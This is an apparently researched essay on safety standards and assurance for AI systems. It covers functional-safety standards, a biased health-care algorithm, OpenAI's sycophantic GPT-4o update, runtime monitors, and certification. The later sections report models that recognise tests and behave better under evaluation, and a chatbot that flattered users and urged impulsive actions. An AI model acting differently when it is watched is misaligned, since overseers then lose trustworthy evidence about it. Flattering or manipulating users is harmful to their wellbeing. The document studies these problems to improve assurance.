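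Researchers also disagree about what kind of failure a learned system has. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI software adds random dangerous failures of its own, while Khlaaf describes the harms as systematic. Khlaaf's description seems better for a model that no longer changes, since the same camera image will normally produce the same mistake. But troublesome images turn up unpredictably, so engineers can still estimate how often a car will fail on a certain kind of road. They need a new estimate whenever they retrain the model or the car drives somewhere different.

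According to *AI at work* (2021), IEC 61508 has rules against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and is neutral at SIL 1. To work around this, the paper describes surrounding the AI with a conventional safety function. For example, a robot arm may move however its AI directs, as long as a light barrier stops it when somebody comes near. This works when the danger has a physical boundary. In Deployment A, hospital staff rank patients with an AI assistant, and a physical sensor cannot detect that an urgent referral is too low on the list.

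ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) reports that established functional-safety standards still did not deal with AI, and that some prohibited it. It offers guidance on using AI in safety functions, but warns that a system that keeps learning gradually departs from the behaviour engineers tested. A more formal specification with the same title is being prepared, and the comment period on a draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

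*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes giving up fixed tables of methods for AI. Developers would instead choose measures for their particular system and argue that these are sufficient, which is essentially a safety case. This avoids requiring methods that don't fit, but it leaves the assessor without a standard list to check the argument against.

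### Standards and the weaknesses of neural networks

Pavlitska and colleagues, whose 2026 study of hazards in automated driving came up earlier, also compared nine standards and laws with the same five weaknesses of neural networks. Besides mishandling unfamiliar data and producing impossible results, networks may compute too slowly, give no understandable reasons or react strongly to small changes in the input. These are their main findings:

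| Document | Treatment of the weaknesses |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (cars) | No explicit mention of neural networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in cars) | The most comprehensive guidance, including on unfamiliar data, small changes in the input and missing explanations |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Covers malicious inputs and unpredictable behaviour, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims |
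| ISO/IEC TR 24028 and TR 24029 (AI in general) | Partial coverage, mainly of robustness, uncertainty and performance |
| EU AI Act | General duties on transparency, robustness and human oversight |

They conclude that these documents do not fully cover the weaknesses. The first row needs a qualification, because ISO/IEC notes that an annex of ISO 21448 describes implications for machine learning. A standard can evidently address the technology without naming neural networks. It may also name a weakness but offer no test for it.

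Some of the weaknesses come from poor training data, which a developer can improve. Others seem inherent in how neural networks work, so requiring better data may do little to fix them. Pavlitska and colleagues give the example of vulnerability to malicious inputs, such as a sticker that makes a network see an empty road where there is a vehicle.

### An American health-care algorithm

Some harm, unlike a car crash, becomes visible only when someone compares many people. US health systems use commercial software to select patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

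The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of illness. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them, and the program rated them healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have found the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the program predicted costs equally well for both groups. It worked as specified, but its developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. A doctor who looked at one patient's score would probably have noticed nothing unusual either.

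Comparing groups takes a fairly large sample. Suppose a program selects 30 per cent of the equally ill patients in one group and 20 per cent in another. With 50 patients from each group, a program that treated both groups the same would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, by chance. With 500 from each, it would do so only about once in 4,000 samples. A small clinic may therefore never have enough patients to detect a serious bias, but a vendor that collects data from many clinics could detect one.

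*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later tested a way to detect this kind of bias with fewer records. It used records from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available, to choose a less biased measure than total cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* used the same case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients a program selects. Bias can also start in a physical instrument. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen, miss low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. An AI model that uses these readings may repeat the error.

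*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the 2019 figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. The figures are therefore not a general estimate of bias in medical AI. The case is still useful to standards writers because it shows how a program can pass a sensible test and treat thousands of patients unfairly.

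### An over-agreeable version of ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could endanger users' mental health.

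Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which gave good results, and a small trial, which suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the favourable results. None of the tests specifically measured excessive agreement.

The trial with users was poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later suspected that this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. A single flattering answer is usually harmless, but the danger is greater for someone who consults the chatbot every day about a delusion or a failing marriage. Testing isolated answers can't show how those conversations develop.

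Nobody has established how many people were harmed, and the withdrawal isn't evidence of the number. OpenAI promised to test for excessive agreement and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if it could not measure them perfectly. This gives more weight to testers who sense that something is wrong, but managers must still be willing to delay a product because of a tester's impression.

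### Models that recognise tests

Standards usually assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Developers have found similar signs in their own models. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one set of automated tests. In the same month, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. Some of the improvement they measured after safety training may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

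Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under test, but engineers had deliberately written the software to do this, and an investigator could find the instructions in the code. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The model may still behave exactly as it would otherwise, so recognising a test is not necessarily deception, but the test results no longer show whether it behaves the same way outside the test.

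Suppose a model behaves safely in all of 10,000 tests. By the usual rule for rare failures, its developer could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. If the model recognised 9,000 of them as tests, only the other 1,000 would be reliable evidence about real use, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 330. This assumes that the developer can tell which tests the model recognised. Counting the tests in which the model remarks that it is being tested is not enough, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

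### Which definitions of harm reach these cases

IEC 61508 defines harm as physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. ISO/IEC keeps this definition in its guidance on AI. The definition suits pressure vessels and robot arms, but it is less clear whether it covers a chatbot user's distress, or cases where a program unfairly passes over a patient who recovers anyway.

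Other definitions of harm are broader. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, include medically recognised damage to psychological health. The draft of EN 18286 is broader still, covering psychological harm, societal harm and fundamental rights.

| Definition | Health-care algorithm | Over-agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Covers a patient whose health suffers, but not unequal treatment alone | Unclear, because "health" could include mental health |
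| EU product liability | Covers a patient whose health suffers, but not discrimination alone | Covers a medically recognised condition, but not ordinary distress |
| Draft of EN 18286 | Covers unequal treatment as an interference with fundamental rights | Covers psychological harm |

Khlaaf includes these harms in her severity scale, whose "critical" category covers manipulation and discrimination that may cause physical or mental injury to several people. Both cases would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, because the harm is spread over many people and does not come from a single large incident.

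A broader definition of harm obliges someone to look for more kinds of harm, but it does not provide a way to measure them. Requiring a medical diagnosis gives courts something they can check, but it excludes people who never see a doctor and does not prove that the chatbot caused the illness. A vague term like "societal harm" covers more but gives an auditor little basis for deciding when a provider has looked hard enough.

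A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the safety evidence, but it falls outside any definition of harm because it injures nobody by itself. A standard could therefore cover this ability in its rules on evidence, for example by requiring developers to report signs that a model recognised a test and to disregard the affected results.

### Looking for hidden failures

Integrity levels fit learned systems poorly, so some researchers have written new process requirements for these systems. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out six stages, from defining the component's task to deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and an argument for the safety case. A separate team plans the final checks, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a check fails.

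The process was demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination in at least 60 per cent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The original method, for other kinds of machine learning, requires training data that is relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and the new process requires the same of the simulator. This would catch many careless mistakes. However, the process assumes that the component's safety requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for that to the wider safety case. The developers of the health-care algorithm could have followed every stage and still produced an excellent predictor of costs. A process requirement should therefore also have someone outside the development team question whether the program predicts the right thing.

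Monitoring in use can find problems that tests missed. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds and apply them to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- One monitor checks whether conditions such as the weather and the aircraft's position are within the operating domain.
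- Another looks for images unlike those in the training data.
- A third looks for signs in the model's internal activity or results that it is likely to be wrong.

An aircraft may need all three, because a model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. But none of them would have flagged the health-care algorithm, which made accurate predictions from ordinary patient records.

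Finding that kind of harm requires comparing patients' outcomes. In Deployment A, the hospital could check every three months whether equally urgent patients wait longer if they are older, disabled or speak little English. A doctor would have to judge urgency without seeing the assistant's ranking, or the comparison could repeat the assistant's mistakes. The hospital would also need sensitive personal data and perhaps several years of records, so a programme shared with other hospitals would work better than checking alone.

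Reports from users are cheaper, and they exposed GPT-4o's flattery quickly because millions of people could see it and complain. They are much less useful when the people harmed don't know what happened. A patient whom a program passes over for extra care usually doesn't know the program exists, so she reports nothing. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe when the people it affects can't see what it does.

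Combining several kinds of evidence helps only if they don't fail for the same reason. If two independent tests each miss a dangerous tendency one time in five, both will miss it only one time in 25. But if the model recognises both as tests, both may miss it almost one time in five. For Deployment B, the coding agent that a developer uses internally, a third test of the same kind would add little. Records of the agent's ordinary work would add more, as would research into the model's internal workings that does not depend on its behaviour.

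Where good evidence is lacking, an authority can limit how a system is used. It could let the hospital's assistant order routine appointments while doctors assign a reserved share of slots to urgent patients. Precautions against unforeseen behaviour by the coding agent, such as backups it can't reach, would also limit the damage if the test results were wrong.

### Should an authority certify what it cannot measure?

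The rules against AI at the higher levels of IEC 61508 come close to the view that nobody should certify a property that cannot be measured. The argument for this view is that buyers treat a certificate as proof that somebody has checked the property. A hospital that buys a "certified safe" assistant will probably watch it less closely, even if the certifier examined only the developer's paperwork. Khlaaf similarly warns that using the vocabulary of safety engineering without its rigour can create a false sense of safety.

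Refusing to deploy a system also harms people if the system would have been safer than what it would replace. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at an industrial sensor manufacturer, makes this point to other safety engineers in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. He expects that someone who used AI in a safety function today would have to defend taking the risk, but that engineers may one day have to defend not using AI that would have prevented an accident. He also thinks that developers should manage their requirements carefully and supply solid proof that their concept works, instead of celebrating a system because it performed well on some data.

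Suppose hospital staff rank 30 of 600 urgent referrals too low each year, and a tested assistant would rank only 18 too low. Refusing to certify the assistant would leave 12 more patients a year waiting too long. The refusal would be justified only if the assistant had hidden faults that delayed at least 12 others, or did some more serious harm.

This is a strong argument against a general ban, but it works only for harm that somebody has measured in both the old system and the new one. The 12 patients are evidence only about delays, so the hospital can't use them to claim that the assistant is less likely to systematically disadvantage one group.

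An authority could therefore issue a narrower certificate that confirms the measured rate of delays, lists the harms nobody has measured, and expires unless the hospital collects the missing data. The hospital should collect the same data on its staff's own rankings, because doctors and booking staff may have disadvantaged the same patients for years without anyone checking.
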